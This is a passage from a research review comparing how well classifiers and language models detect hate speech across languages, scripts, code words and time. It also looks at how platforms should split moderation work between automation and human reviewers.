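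Other models make the opposite mistake. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) describes a model that, after training on English data, was nearly perfect on harmless HateCheck cases in every language tested. The English training generally lowered its scores in other languages.

*SEAHateCheck* includes Singlish, the everyday language of Singapore. Although Singlish is based on English, OpenAI's o3, the best of 12 models before any extra training, scored lower in it (83.1) than in Indonesian (89.0), Vietnamese (87.6), Tamil (86.0) or Malay (85.9). The comparison is a little unfair to Singlish, because only the Singlish and Mandarin tests include deliberately disguised spellings.

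Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026), in *Unseen Harm*, came closest to comparing the same content in two languages. Five language models each classified about 4,500 Urdu posts as hateful, offensive or normal, then translated them into English and classified the translations. Depending on the model, 15.9% to 31.6% of posts got a different label in English. The share labelled normal in Urdu but flagged in English ranged from 2.4% for GPT-4o to 9.9% for Qwen-2.5, a small open model.

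Some of the label changes come from the translations. When three of the models classified 125 posts translated by Google, 12–15% of the labels changed, compared with 19–25% with a weaker translation program. The changes also don't show which label was right. A post flagged only in English could be hate speech that the model missed in Urdu, or a harmless post that sounded worse in translation.

### Ordinary tweets from one day

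All these tests use collections in which hateful posts are common. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses random samples from all the tweets posted on 21 September 2022, with 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages and another 20,000 from each of four countries where most tweets are in English. Three people labelled each tweet, and on average only 0.7% were hateful.

The researchers measured average precision. A system ranks the tweets from most to least likely to be hateful, and its score is high if the hateful ones are near the top. A random ranking scores about as high as the share of tweets that are hateful, which is around 1% in German. The table compares the Perspective service's performance on these tweets and on HateCheck.

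| Language | HateCheck | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|
| French | 96.9 | 37.7 |
| Spanish | 96.0 | 34.1 |
| German | 96.0 | 18.8 |
| Portuguese | 94.6 | 14.5 |
| Indonesian | – | 11.1 |
| Arabic | 89.6 | 10.2 |
| English | 95.1 | 10.1 |
| Turkish (not supported by Perspective) | – | 6.5 |

Detection was far worse in English than in French on random tweets, although the two were almost level on HateCheck. Results also varied widely within English. Perspective scored 42.9 on tweets from India, 12.3 on those from the United States and 8.6 on those from Nigeria. A classifier trained on Nigerian tweets scored 30.9 in Nigeria, although it was trained with a definition of hate speech similar to the one used in the test.

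Much of the hate in the English tweets was about politics, which English research datasets rarely cover. Tonneau and colleagues suggest that this is why the English score was low. Across the 12 samples, scores were higher where research datasets covered the same targets as real hate speech (a correlation of 0.76). The amount of labelled data did not correlate significantly with the scores.

The rarity of hate speech probably matters too. Only 0.4% of the English tweets were hateful, compared with 1.7% of the Indian ones, and average precision tends to be lower when there is less to find. Perspective's score was about 25 times the random level for both English and India, and about 19 times for German. Dividing by the random level is only a rough correction, and just 80 of the 20,000 English tweets were hateful, but the result suggests that English wasn't as hard as the table implies.

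Detection failed most clearly in Turkish. Moderators who reviewed the 10% of tweets that the best system ranked highest would find 70–90% of the hateful tweets in most of the samples, but only about 40% in Turkish.

### Word structure

Languages that build long words produce more forms that are missing from a filter's list or a model's training data. German builds such words by compounding, and Turkish by stacking endings. *Evlerimizden* ("from our houses") consists of *ev* ("house") and endings for the plural, "our" and "from". A Turkish noun can have 84 forms, because it can be singular or plural, has seven options for the possessor (including none) and takes six cases. A filter that matches whole words needs an entry for each form of an insult, whereas an English noun usually needs only two.

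Rare word forms can also cause trouble for language models, because a tokeniser may split them into fragments that carry little meaning. The evidence comes from general language tests, where, for example, BERT represents the meanings of German compounds less well than those of English ones. None of the cross-language hate speech studies above isolates the effect of word structure.

Their scores don't fit a simple version of this explanation either. After training, LLaMA scored 90 in German, Spanish and Turkish, although Spanish lacks German's free compounding and Turkish's long chains of endings. It scored 75 in Chinese, whose words have almost no endings. Word structure could still matter for creative insults, since an overall score can hide poor results on new compounds.

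### Script

Chinese writing allows disguises that English lacks. A writer can replace a character with another that sounds the same, write the components of a character separately, or switch to pinyin, the standard spelling in Latin letters. *Multilingual HateCheck* tests all three. Its model flagged 89% of the hateful sentences with sound-alike characters, 88% of those with split characters and 77% of those in pinyin. It flagged 83% of hateful German sentences with missing letters, so the Chinese disguises weren't unusually effective. However, the model may have reacted to other words in the sentences, since it also flagged about a fifth of neutral Mandarin statements that named a protected group.

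Text written in Latin letters instead of a language's usual script seems to be a more general weakness. The model caught only 61% of hateful sentences in Arabizi, an informal way of writing Arabic with Latin letters and digits, which was its lowest score on any Arabic spelling test. The Hindi test cases, which had the lowest overall score, were all in Latin letters, as was the Urdu dataset on which GPT-4o scored 45. Many people write this way out of habit rather than to hide anything. Models have probably been trained on little text of this kind, but neither study compares the same posts in both scripts, so the script may not be the cause.

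Korean poses a different problem because its letters are grouped into syllable blocks, and computers usually store each of the 11,172 possible blocks as one character. The first syllable of *Hanguk* ("Korea") is 한. Changing its vowel produces 헌, which a program treats as an unrelated character, even though two of the three letters are the same. A filter can detect the resemblance if it splits the blocks into letters before matching. Such changes plausibly make Korean hate speech harder to detect, but the comparisons above don't measure this.

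Spelling can complicate detection in Latin-script languages too. Delaval, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *ToxiFrench* that French has many spellings for the sound [e], including *é*, *er*, *ez* and *ai*. Writers can therefore respell a word so that it looks unfamiliar but sounds the same.

### Mixed languages

People often mix languages within a sentence or even a word, and a filter with a word list for only one language will miss part of what they write. *Word-Level Detection of Code-Mixed Hate Speech with Multilingual Domain Transfer* (Niederreiter and Gromann, 2025) studies this mixing in German rap lyrics, which contain a lot of English.

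They trained three versions of XLM-R, a multilingual relative of BERT, to mark each profane word. One learned from German sentences, one from separate German and English sentences, and one from sentences that mix the two languages. They also tested three large language models without training them for the task. The second test set below combines German, English and mixed sentences from several sources. The last column shows how many of 13 newly coined words in the lyrics each system found.

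| System | Labelled sentences in its datasets | F1, rap lyrics | F1, several sources | New words found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 585 | 72.4 | 65.5 | 11 |
| German and English | 1,810 | 82.7 | 81.4 | 11 |
| Mixed sentences | 250 | 59.2 | 62.3 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | – | 60.7 | 58.8 | 12 |
| Mistral Large | – | 80.7 | 59.6 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | – | 62.5 | 50.2 | 5 |

Adding English training data improved the German model by 10 points on the lyrics and 16 on the broader test. This suggests that a moderation system for German posts needs to detect English insults as well. But the two-language version also had about three times as many labelled sentences, so some of the gain may come from more data. The version trained on mixed sentences had the fewest, which could explain why it did worst of the three.

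The results for new words are less impressive than they look, because 12 of the 13 words contain a part that is vulgar or insulting by itself, such as *Dreckstoys*, from *Dreck* ("filth") and the English "toys". A good substring filter could catch most of them. The exception is *Facedrive*, which combines two harmless parts but has a degrading sexual meaning in the lyrics. Only the version trained on mixed sentences found it. The study also covers explicit profanity, much of which wouldn't count as hate speech under the UN definition.

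Few tests use actual hate speech that mixes languages. *HateCheckHIn* (2022) added six kinds of multilingual test to a Hindi version of HateCheck, and every model, all now several years old, did very poorly on them. Kara-Isitt and colleagues found no hate speech dataset that mixes English with Urdu in its own script, so they used an emotion dataset in Latin letters.

### Labelled posts, word lists and moderators

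Researchers have studied abuse detection far more in English than in other languages. Kara-Isitt and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of all 205 papers from nine editions of the main research workshop on online abuse. They found more than 100 on English, five or six on German, one or two on French, and none on Urdu or Bengali. Commercial services also omit some languages. Perspective, for example, never supported Urdu.

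Training on labelled posts helps when a model has had little exposure to a language. Pangea, a multilingual model whose original training left out Tagalog, scored 53.8 on the Tagalog cases in *SEAHateCheck*, the lowest of the 12 models. After training on labelled posts that included 5,000 in Tagalog, it scored 67.8. But Gemma, another open model, fell from 77.0 to 65.0 in Mandarin after training. The researchers suspect that the training posts contained too few disguised spellings, although Gemma improved by 12 points in Singlish, where the tests also include disguised spellings.

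Training on posts from other languages can improve detection in one language and worsen it in another. When Bokaei and colleagues trained one model on all 14 languages together, its German score rose from 90 to 94, but its Persian score fell from 80 to 64. Training on a smaller group of languages that had worked well together raised the German score to 95 and the Persian score to 83.

A dictionary may be cheaper than thousands of labelled posts. *Do LLMs Know What Luxembourgish Borrows?* (Hosseini-Kivanani, 2026) tested this on Luxembourgish, which borrows many words from French and German. Three language models had to decide whether a word in a news sentence was native or borrowed, and from which language. For example, *Pompjeeën* ("firefighters") comes from the French *pompier*.

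Without help, the models were right 25–35% of the time, close to chance. The researcher then gave them up to 30 lines of information about each word, from a dictionary, a table of synonyms and a list of typical spelling changes. Accuracy rose to 71–81%, and the smallest model became nearly as accurate as the largest.

This is a general language test, so it supports only a cautious inference about hate speech. The added information often included the language a word came from, which was most of the answer. The correct labels also came from a program that used similar spelling patterns. The models still struggled with the related task of deciding whether a word was a "lexical innovation", even though the study counted every borrowing as one. A dictionary of local insults would probably help a model with listed words but not newly invented ones.

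Differences in the number of human moderators could widen the gap on real platforms, but none of these studies measures their effect. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report their moderation staff and the accuracy of their automated moderation for each official language of the member states. This requirement covers German and French but not Urdu or Korean. Tonneau and colleagues say that transparency reports omit detailed performance figures or make them hard to interpret, but the source they cite dates from 2021, before the act applied. An error rate based on successful appeals would leave out every hateful post the software never flagged.

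### Knowledge that doesn't transfer

A model trained in one language can often recognise open abuse in another. Bokaei and colleagues found that a model trained on Persian posts flagged a French death wish containing a racial insult. Allusions were much harder to detect. A model trained on Spanish posts missed a Chinese comment that disparaged women indirectly by blaming the Yang family for the disgrace of a Tang dynasty emperor. A model trained on Korean posts did better on comments of this kind.

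Models trained on one language and tested on another generally did better when the two languages had similar structures (a correlation of 0.46). The researchers suspect from reading examples that shared culture also helps, but they didn't measure this. Their explanation would also apply to altered German proverbs, because a model trained on posts in other languages may not connect the original saying with the attack.

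Much can go wrong even in a language with plenty of text, such as French. Delaval and colleagues collected 53,622 comments posted on a French video game forum between 2011 and 2025. They tested models on a set of 1,388 comments, half of them toxic. Their definition of toxicity covers anything likely to cause distress or make people feel unwelcome, so it is much broader than hate speech.

| System | Accuracy | Toxic comments caught | Harmless comments flagged |
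|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84% | 99% | 30% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 75% | 22% |
| Llama Guard, a safety model from Meta | 68% | 38% | 3% |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 77% | 66% | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B, after training on French comments | 87% | 85% | 12% |

Training on French comments let a model with only four billion parameters beat GPT-4o. There is little room for improvement on this test, because two human annotators agreed on only about 90% of a sample. But the study has no matching English test, so it doesn't show that French is harder than English.

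GPT-4o-mini also scored about 87%, the best result without training, but it had helped label the comments. When it judged a comment harmless, the researchers normally kept that label without a human check. People agreed with almost all such labels in a sample of 500, but if GPT-4o-mini missed a rare code word, the test could still count the mistake as a correct answer.

Delaval and colleagues report a failure involving *Suédois* ("Swedes"), used for people of North African descent. They say an outsider would miss the meaning too. A French speaker who doesn't know how the forum uses the word would think the comment was about Sweden. Like *Goldstück*, the word is common and its spelling is normal, so neither the script nor the structure of French explains the failure.

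## Which methods make detection more robust, and for how long?

An operator who learns what *Suédois* means on a French forum can add the word to a list, train a classifier on posts that use it, or define it in a language model's prompt. It is harder to notice such words early and to repeat the work as people coin new ones.

### Updating the word list

Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini (2025), in *Evolving Hate Speech Online*, automated part of this work for English. Their system has four steps:

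1. Merge six public lists of abusive words, then remove duplicates, non-English words and words that are usually harmless. One of the lists included "India". This left 749 words.
2. Compute embeddings for the words in a collection of tweets, and select every word whose embedding has a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 to that of a listed word.
3. Check the selected words by hand. The researchers rejected 36% of them.
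4. Mark which listed words occur in each post, and give these marks to a BERT model along with its usual representation of the text.

The list grew to as many as 1,433 words. The abstract says that the system is 95% accurate on most of the datasets, but the results don't support this. The researchers tested six BERT-based models on six datasets, and only one model reached 95% on more than one of them. These are its accuracy scores:

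| Test set | No list | Original list | Enlarged list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | 82% | 89% | 83% |
| Founta and colleagues | 84% | 87% | 85% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 77% | 82% | 84% |
| HateCheck | 81% | 92% | 93% |
| ToxicSpan | 83% | 87% | 95% |
| ToxiGen | 85% | 95% | 96% |

Most of the improvement came from having a list at all, rather than from the new words. The new words helped a lot on ToxicSpan, made little difference on three datasets and lowered accuracy on the other two. Across this model and three others, the enlarged list did better than the original in 12 of 24 comparisons, the same in 5 and worse in 7.

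Ali and colleagues also ran their system on 76,378 unlabelled tweets from 2021 and 2022. It flagged 663, and a commercial service flagged 678, with 598 in common. Only the new system flagged "typical sigma behavior", which isn't hate speech under the UN definition. It missed a tweet that called someone a halfwit, because the word wasn't on its list.

This method should work best for compounds and blends that have already spread. If many people write *Krimigrant* where others write a listed insult, the two words will have similar embeddings. The method can't find an altered proverb, which may contain no unusual word. Someone also has to check the candidates after every update, and the system has no step for removing old entries. A lexicon like *HALTT*, which tracks the senses of hateful words over more than a century, could help an operator decide which entries are out of date.

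### Searching for code words

A word like *Goldstück* is harder to find this way, because in most text it has its ordinary meaning and therefore ordinary neighbours. *Surfacing contextual hate speech words within social media* (Taylor, Peignon and Chen, 2017) dealt with this by comparing text from white supremacist websites, and from Twitter users connected to the sites' writers, against a general sample of tweets.

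Extremists used "skypes", for example, as a code word for Jewish people. In general tweets, the words used most like it in a sentence included "whatsapp" and "snapchat", while in extremist text they included "cockroaches" and "animals".

The program selected words that were more common in the extremist text and had at least one known hate word among their five nearest neighbours. This produced 55 strong candidates, and a looser rule added 262 weaker ones. The researchers tested the idea by asking about 50 people to rate posts containing ten hand-picked words, two of them controls. The majority recognised hateful uses in the extremist text with an F1 of 0.93, without being told what the code words meant. This shows that people can often infer a hidden meaning from context, but the test didn't measure how many of the program's 317 candidates were really code words.

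*Linguistic Patterns for Code Word Resilient Hate Speech Identification* (Calderón, Balani and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier designed to detect hate speech without knowing the code word. It learns short patterns, such as "stupid \*", in which a wildcard replaces the topic word. It could therefore flag a post containing *Krimigrant* the first time anyone used the word, if the surrounding words matched a hostile pattern it had learned.

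The classifier's F1 was 90.7, 91.1 and 82.9 on three Twitter datasets, compared with 84.3, 81.0 and 77.7 for the strongest earlier system. But these datasets weren't designed to test code words. Three of the comparison classifiers have identical scores on the first two datasets, so those two may overlap. Some patterns the classifier learned, such as "funny how \*" and "makes no \*", are common in harmless conversation.

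Dog whistles are expressions with an innocent meaning for the general public and another for insiders. In *Making FETCH! Happen* (2025), Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues tested whether programs can use known dog whistles to find unknown ones. They gave the programs a fifth of the dog whistles known to occur in each of three text collections, and the programs had to find the rest. For two of the collections, the correct answers came from a hand-made glossary of about 340 dog whistles published with *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023).

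The researchers' own method first finds posts similar in meaning to posts with a known dog whistle. It then either prompts a language model to list the dog whistles in the posts it found, or keeps only those that seem hateful or coded and extracts their keywords. The table shows F0.5, a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision.

| Collection | Second step | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
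| Reddit posts that all contain a dog whistle | Language model | 20.3% | 56.3% | 23.3 |
| Gab, a far-right platform | Keywords | 14.8% | 1.7% | 5.7 |
| Twitter | Keywords | 10.0% | 1.5% | 4.6 |
| Twitter | Language model | 0.9% | 60.3% | 1.2 |

On Twitter, the keyword version found about 2 of the 136 hidden expressions. The language model found 82, but about 99% of its suggestions were counted as wrong. These scores are somewhat too low, because genuine dog whistles missing from the glossary counted as errors. The language models were also small and from 2024 or earlier, and a current one might do much better.

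Recent expressions were especially hard to find. The systems mostly returned older, better-known terms and missed "jogger", which became a racist code word in 2020. Dog whistles that are already known seem easier to interpret. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) used language models to separate coded from ordinary uses of known expressions, which is what an operator would need to do with *Goldstück*.

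All these searches work best when a term recurs, because rare words don't get useful embeddings and a program can't compare how often two groups use a word that has appeared only once. A language model can flag a strange word in a single post, but a moderator would need more examples to be sure it was an established code. The searches would therefore miss many of the rare compounds that Bick found. The pattern classifier is a partial exception because only the surrounding phrase has to recur, not the word itself.

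### Monitoring new words

An operator can also look for new words of every kind and then check which ones are hostile. Tomaszewska, Czerski and colleagues (2025), in *NEON*, describe a tool that does the first step for Polish. It scans news feeds and websites every day, discards words that appear in older collections of Polish text, and applies a series of filters before a language model makes the final selection.

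In a test on 233,538 web documents, the tool narrowed 200,696 candidates to 1,056. People judged 968 of these to be real neologisms, a precision of 92%. The language model raised precision from 80%, but it removed more real neologisms (417) than false candidates (267).

Some of the other filters would be a problem for hateful wordplay:

- **Frequency.** A word must appear in more than five documents, which excludes one-off coinages. This filter cost the tool only two of the 609 test words that had reached it, but the researchers had added up to 100 web pages about each test word beforehand.
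- **Similarity.** The tool discards words that look too much like a known word, since they may be typing errors. A similar rule for German could discard *Sprenggläubiger*, which differs from an ordinary word by one letter.
- **Length.** A word can have at most 20 letters. *Migrantenheuschreckenplage* has 26.

An operator could relax these rules, but would then have to review many more typing errors. The tool also monitors websites rather than comments or private groups, where new insults may appear first.

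After the tool finds a word, a language model writes a definition. Tomaszewska and colleagues tested two models on 81 Polish words that a dictionary project registered in 2024.

| Examples supplied | Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% correct | 43% correct |
| Three | 85% | 94% |
| Five | 88% | 96% |

GPT-4o marked these answers. Three people checked the definitions written with five examples and broadly agreed with its marks, although two were stricter. Most of the gain came from the first three examples, so a moderator may not need many posts to learn what a new word means. But the test excluded words with fewer than five examples, and the newest insults will often have fewer.

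### Training on posts written to fool the model

A classifier can also learn from examples that people write to fool it. Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, did this in four rounds, beginning with a model trained on 11 English datasets. In each round, trained annotators entered hateful and harmless posts, trying to make the model misclassify them, and immediately saw how it labelled each one. The researchers then added these posts to the training data and trained a new model.

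From the second round on, annotators also made small edits that reversed the correct label. They might replace "black people" with "the local council", so that an attack no longer targeted a protected group. This trains a model to use the whole sentence instead of relying on particular words.

In the table, the last column shows how well the model that annotators faced in each round did on test posts from round 4.

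| Round | What annotators wrote | Posts that fooled the model | Macro-F1 on round 4 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anything they thought would fool it | 54.7% | 60.9 |
| 2 | Posts aimed at known weaknesses | 34.3% | 60.9 |
| 3 | Posts inspired by real online hate | 27.8% | 74.8 |
| 4 | The same, with an assigned target group | 27.7% | 76.0 |

The model became much harder to fool, although progress nearly stopped after the third round. The annotators were also getting better at fooling it, so the error rates may understate the model's progress. On HateCheck, accuracy rose from 60% for the first model to 95% for the last. Some of that gain may come from the second round, when the instructions covered many of the weaknesses HateCheck tests.

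Indirect hate remained difficult to detect. Across the rounds, the model misclassified 46% of posts expressing subtle hostility, compared with 18% of threats. Altered proverbs and ironic praise would mostly fall into the subtle group. Annotators can write examples of any device, but a model trained on one altered proverb won't necessarily recognise another, because that also requires knowledge of the original proverb.

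The method is expensive. Vidgen and colleagues employed 20 annotators for varying hours over four months, at £16 an hour, and produced 41,255 entries.

Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, created a German successor called GAHD with less work. Seven annotators worked 30 hours each, and two more joined for the last round. They wrote freely only in the first round. For the others, the researchers gave them material to start from:

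- **Round 2.** Machine translations of posts from the English project that fooled the German model. Annotators checked whether each one made sense in German.
- **Round 3.** Newspaper sentences that the model had wrongly flagged. It flagged 8,056 of a million sentences, and nearly all of those that annotators checked were harmless.
- **Round 4.** Difficult posts from earlier rounds, which annotators edited to reverse the label.

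GAHD contains 10,996 examples. Training on them raised macro-F1 by 18 to 20 points, both on new GAHD examples and on the German version of HateCheck. The model caught 90% of the indirect insults in HateCheck, up from 75%. Scores on ordinary German datasets fell slightly.

The mix of examples mattered a lot. Adding only 800 newspaper sentences cut the share of indirect insults caught to 44%, probably because nearly all of them were harmless and the model learned to flag too little. Adding 800 translated posts raised it to 98%. Translation is an easy way to teach a model about indirect hostility in general, but it can't supply German wordplay like *Krimigrant*. GAHD labels each example only as hate speech or not, so the scores don't show how well the model handles compounds or blends.

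Being harder to fool may not help a model with new language. *Hatevolution* tested four models from the English project on sentences in which a neologism replaces an ordinary word. The first model's classification changed in 3.5% of cases, compared with 5.0% to 6.5% for the three later ones. The first model also had the highest F1 on these sentences. The differences are small, but they don't suggest that the extra rounds made the models better at handling new words.

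### Giving a language model more context

An operator can teach a language model a word without retraining it, by putting an explanation in its instructions. *Explain the Flag* (2026) shows how to build a glossary with little manual work. A program downloads the words that Wiktionary categorises as derogatory or offensive in English or Greek. Claude Sonnet 3.7 then removes those with no derogatory use and combines each remaining word's definitions into one description that marks the derogatory senses. Such a description would be useful for *Goldstück*, since it would give the model both meanings.

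Rerunning the program updates such a glossary, but only with words that Wiktionary's volunteers have added. Wiktionary has few of the German derogatory compounds that Wiegand and colleagues collected, so a German operator would have to add many by hand.

Example posts are an alternative to definitions. Tomaszewska and colleagues compared the two by asking models whether each of the 81 Polish words was positive, neutral or negative. A language model generated the definitions used in this test.

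| Information supplied | Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples | 64 correct | 57 correct |
| A definition | 60 | 60 |
| Both | 59 | 56 |

Neither kind of information was clearly better, and supplying both didn't help. The results differed by only a few words, and the test had no version without context, so it doesn't show how much either kind helped. The test also concerned the tone of a word, not whether a particular post was hateful.

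Studies of hateful words suggest that context helps most when a word is new to the model. Search results helped SeTox recognise new toxic expressions, but definitions did little to help models judge familiar slurs. A list of the ways people hide meaning helped models detect coded posts. Such a list takes less work to maintain than a glossary because it changes more slowly than the vocabulary.

The rest of a conversation could also help by showing what the writer thinks. In the first round of the German project, some annotators quoted hate speech without indicating whether they agreed with it. Goldzycher and colleagues couldn't label such posts reliably, so they asked for hints about the writer's attitude. On a platform, the previous message may provide that hint. This benefit is plausible, but none of these experiments measured it by testing a model with and without the surrounding thread.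 A thread also contains other people's insults, which a model could wrongly attribute to the writer.

### How quickly detection goes out of date

The best German evidence comes from a large newspaper whose moderators check every comment before publication. In *No Time Like the Present*, Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022) used 256,173 of its comments, about 7% of which moderators had rejected. They trained one classifier only on comments from before the test period (November 2019 to June 2020) and another on the same number of comments from the full time span, including the test months. They tested both on comments that neither had seen.

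| Test month | F1, older comments only | F1, whole period | Recall, older comments only | Recall, whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.655 | 0.693 | 0.661 | 0.693 |
| January 2020 | 0.641 | 0.651 | 0.655 | 0.659 |
| March 2020 | 0.525 | 0.642 | 0.603 | 0.677 |
| June 2020 | 0.473 | 0.572 | 0.605 | 0.666 |

The first classifier lost 18 points of F1 in about seven months. Outdated training can't explain all of this, because the classifier trained on the whole period lost 12 points too. F1 may also exaggerate the decline. In most months it is lower than both precision and recall, which is impossible for a single category, so the figures are probably averages of the scores for accepted and rejected comments. Such an average can fall just because the proportion of rejected comments changes. Average recall, which doesn't depend on that proportion, fell by about 6 points for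 the first classifier and 3 for the second.

Nearly all of the first classifier's loss in recall came by March, when the pandemic filled the comments with new vocabulary. *Corona* appeared over 3,000 times in March and April. This suggests that a classifier can go out of date suddenly when the news changes, rather than gradually. The classifiers relied only on words and word pairs, so they could not interpret new compounds. One based on letter sequences or subword tokens might have lost less recall.

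Justen and colleagues cite an Italian study by Florio and colleagues that found a larger loss. Two classifiers trained on tweets from 2015 to 2017 lost 23 and 28 points of F1 between September 2018 and February 2019. The classifier that lost 23 points was a version of BERT, so a more capable model didn't solve the problem.

Differences between datasets can also look like a loss of accuracy over time. Ali and colleagues report that an older classifier's accuracy fell from 90% to 76% on another dataset. They attribute the drop to changes in language, but both datasets date from about 2017, so differences in labelling or sampling are a more likely explanation.

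*Hatevolution* also reports declining scores for most of 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60. However, hateful posts also became rarer in the test data, falling from about 50% to 29%, judging by the scores of one model that apparently labeled every post harmless. If GPT-4o had made errors at the same rates in both years, that change alone would have lowered its F1 to about 0.64, so most of its decline is not evidence that changes in language made hate speech harder to detect.

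The same study's neologism test is more direct evidence because the sentences in each pair differ by only one word. Six of the 20 models changed their verdict more than 10% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 9.4% of the time. On average, the models changed their verdicts most often for words formed from existing ones, such as blends. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

Retraining on recent posts seems to help. When Justen and colleagues trained classifiers on four-month blocks of comments, F1 fell by up to 31 points on later blocks but hardly at all on earlier ones. They suggest retraining regularly and dropping old comments. People still have to label some new comments, but an operator can reduce that work by choosing the ones the classifier rates with the least confidence. This selection may miss the best-disguised insults, since a classifier can rate a post about a *Goldstück* as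 harmless with high confidence.

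## What should platforms automate, and what should people decide?

Suppose a platform receives a million posts, 1% of which break its hate speech rules, and its classifier flags 80% of the violating posts and 5% of the harmless ones. That would be a good result in most of the tests described so far.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmless | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
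| All | 57,500 | 942,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 8,000 of the 57,500 flagged posts are violations, a precision of about 14%. If the platform deletes every flagged post, about six out of seven deletions are mistakes. Harmless posts outnumber violating ones by 99 to 1, so even a low error rate on them produces more false flags than correct ones. To reach 90% precision with the same recall, the classifier could flag only about 890 harmless posts, or 0.09% of all harmless posts.

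The same flags are much more useful for deciding what moderators read. Moderators find one violation in every hundred posts if they read at random, but one in every seven if they read only flagged posts. At 30 seconds per post, the flagged posts take about 480 hours to read, compared with 8,300 hours for the full million. A false flag then takes up half a minute of a moderator's time instead of causing someone's post to be wrongly removed.

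That works only if the moderators decide well. If they judge nine out of ten flagged posts correctly, they remove 7,200 violating posts and 4,950 harmless ones. Precision rises from 14% to 59%, but two in five removals are still wrong. Moderators see the 2,000 violating posts that the classifier missed, many of them perhaps wordplay, only if users report them.

### Two posts that reviewers left up

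Even reporting a post may not get it removed. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, has examined two posts that attacked people through wordplay and stayed up despite repeated reports.

The Oversight Board's *Knin cartoon* decision concerns an edited version of Disney's Pied Piper cartoon, which a Croatian Facebook page posted in December 2021. The video renames Hamelin as Knin, a Croatian city, and its piper comes from Čavoglave, a village known for an anti-Serb war song. He leads the rats into a tractor, which vanishes, and everyone else lives happily ever after. Croatian forces retook Knin in 1995, and some of the Serbs who fled did so on tractors. Much like an altered proverb, the video relies on what its audience already knows. It never mentions Serbs, but viewers who know this history understand that the rats represent them.

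The Oversight Board's *Post in Polish targeting trans people* concerns an April 2023 picture of curtains in the colours of the transgender flag. The text called them curtains that "hang themselves", a pun on suicide, and added "spring cleaning" with a heart. The user had written "I am a transphobe" in their profile.

| | Croatian video | Polish post |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 397, including 362 for hate speech | 12, from 11 users |
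| What automation did | Rejected a later report because reviewers had already cleared the video several times | Closed 10 of the 12 reports and 2 of the 3 appeals |
| What reviewers decided | No violation, in about 40 separate decisions | No violation, in all 3 decisions |
| What the Board recommended | Tell reviewers that the rules cover implicit references to a group if people would reasonably understand them; notify everyone who reported a post if Meta changes its decision | State that the suicide rules also protect groups; tell reviewers that a flag can stand for the people it represents |

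Meta removed both posts after the Board took up the cases.

The reviewers all spoke Croatian and may well have understood the video, but the Oversight Board concluded that the reviewers thought the rules required an explicit comparison between Serbs and rats. Meta tells reviewers to apply the letter of its policy and not to judge intent, so that decisions are consistent. Meta itself first decided that the video broke only the spirit of the policy, and later that it broke the letter too.

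In the Polish case, Meta said its reviewers' decisions matched a strict reading of its internal guidelines, which treat an attack on a flag as an attack on a concept, not on people. A better understanding of the pun might therefore not have changed those decisions. A language model that follows the same guidelines could make the same mistake in every similar case.

Automation made the early mistakes harder to correct. The first hate speech report about the Polish post received low scores for severity and virality, so no reviewer saw it. Meta's system then grouped the later hate speech reports with the first one, and no reviewer saw those either. The Oversight Board accepts that grouping reports is reasonable on a large platform, but points out that doing so makes the first decision more important. In the Croatian case, automatic closing may also have kept reviewers from noticing that the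 video was spreading. The video had over 380,000 views, yet nobody sent it to Meta's specialist teams.

A list of known code words wouldn't have caught the Polish post. Experts told the Board that curtains weren't a recurring code for transgender people. But the Board mentions the user's profile as a clue, along with the number of reports, which was high for a post with fewer than 50 reactions. When a post has many reports for its number of reactions, a platform could send it to a specialist, even if the joke is new.

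These two cases don't show how often reviewers miss wordplay, because the Board selects only a few cases and looks for ones that raise wider problems. They also predate Meta's current language-model systems.

### Who is harmed by broader detection

The platform in the opening example could set its classifier to flag more posts. If it then caught 90% of violating posts but flagged 10% of harmless ones, it would find 1,000 more violating posts and flag 49,500 more harmless ones, about 50 for every extra violation. Those harmless posts are much more likely to come from some people than from others.

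One such group is people who use a slur about themselves. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 19 teams built programs to recognise reclaimed terms in posts about LGBTQ+ topics. Five native speakers labelled each post. The scores below are for programs given only the text, and agreement between labellers is measured with Krippendorff's alpha.

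| Language | Posts | Reclaimed | Agreement between labellers | Best macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1,811 | 19% | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 1,461 | 15% | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| English | 1,711 | 9% | 0.16 | 0.64 |

The English score is worse than it looks, because a program that labelled every post "not reclaimed" would score about 0.48. *Challenger at MultiPRIDE*, by Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara, describes one of the better English entries. Its published scores imply that the entry recognised 19 of 59 reclaimed uses and wrongly labelled 45 other posts as reclaimed. The labellers barely agreed with each other on the English posts, so some of the "correct" answers are doubtful.

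The Italian score may overstate how well the programs work. Most of the non-reclaimed Italian test posts contained the ordinary word *trans*, which was rarely labelled as reclaimed, so a program could classify many posts correctly from the vocabulary alone. Those posts also show that "not reclaimed" doesn't mean hateful, so a mistake in this test wouldn't always lead a platform to delete something. One respelling of an Italian slur for gay men appeared only in reclaimed uses, so a filter that corrected the spelling would remove the best sign that the writer was friendly.

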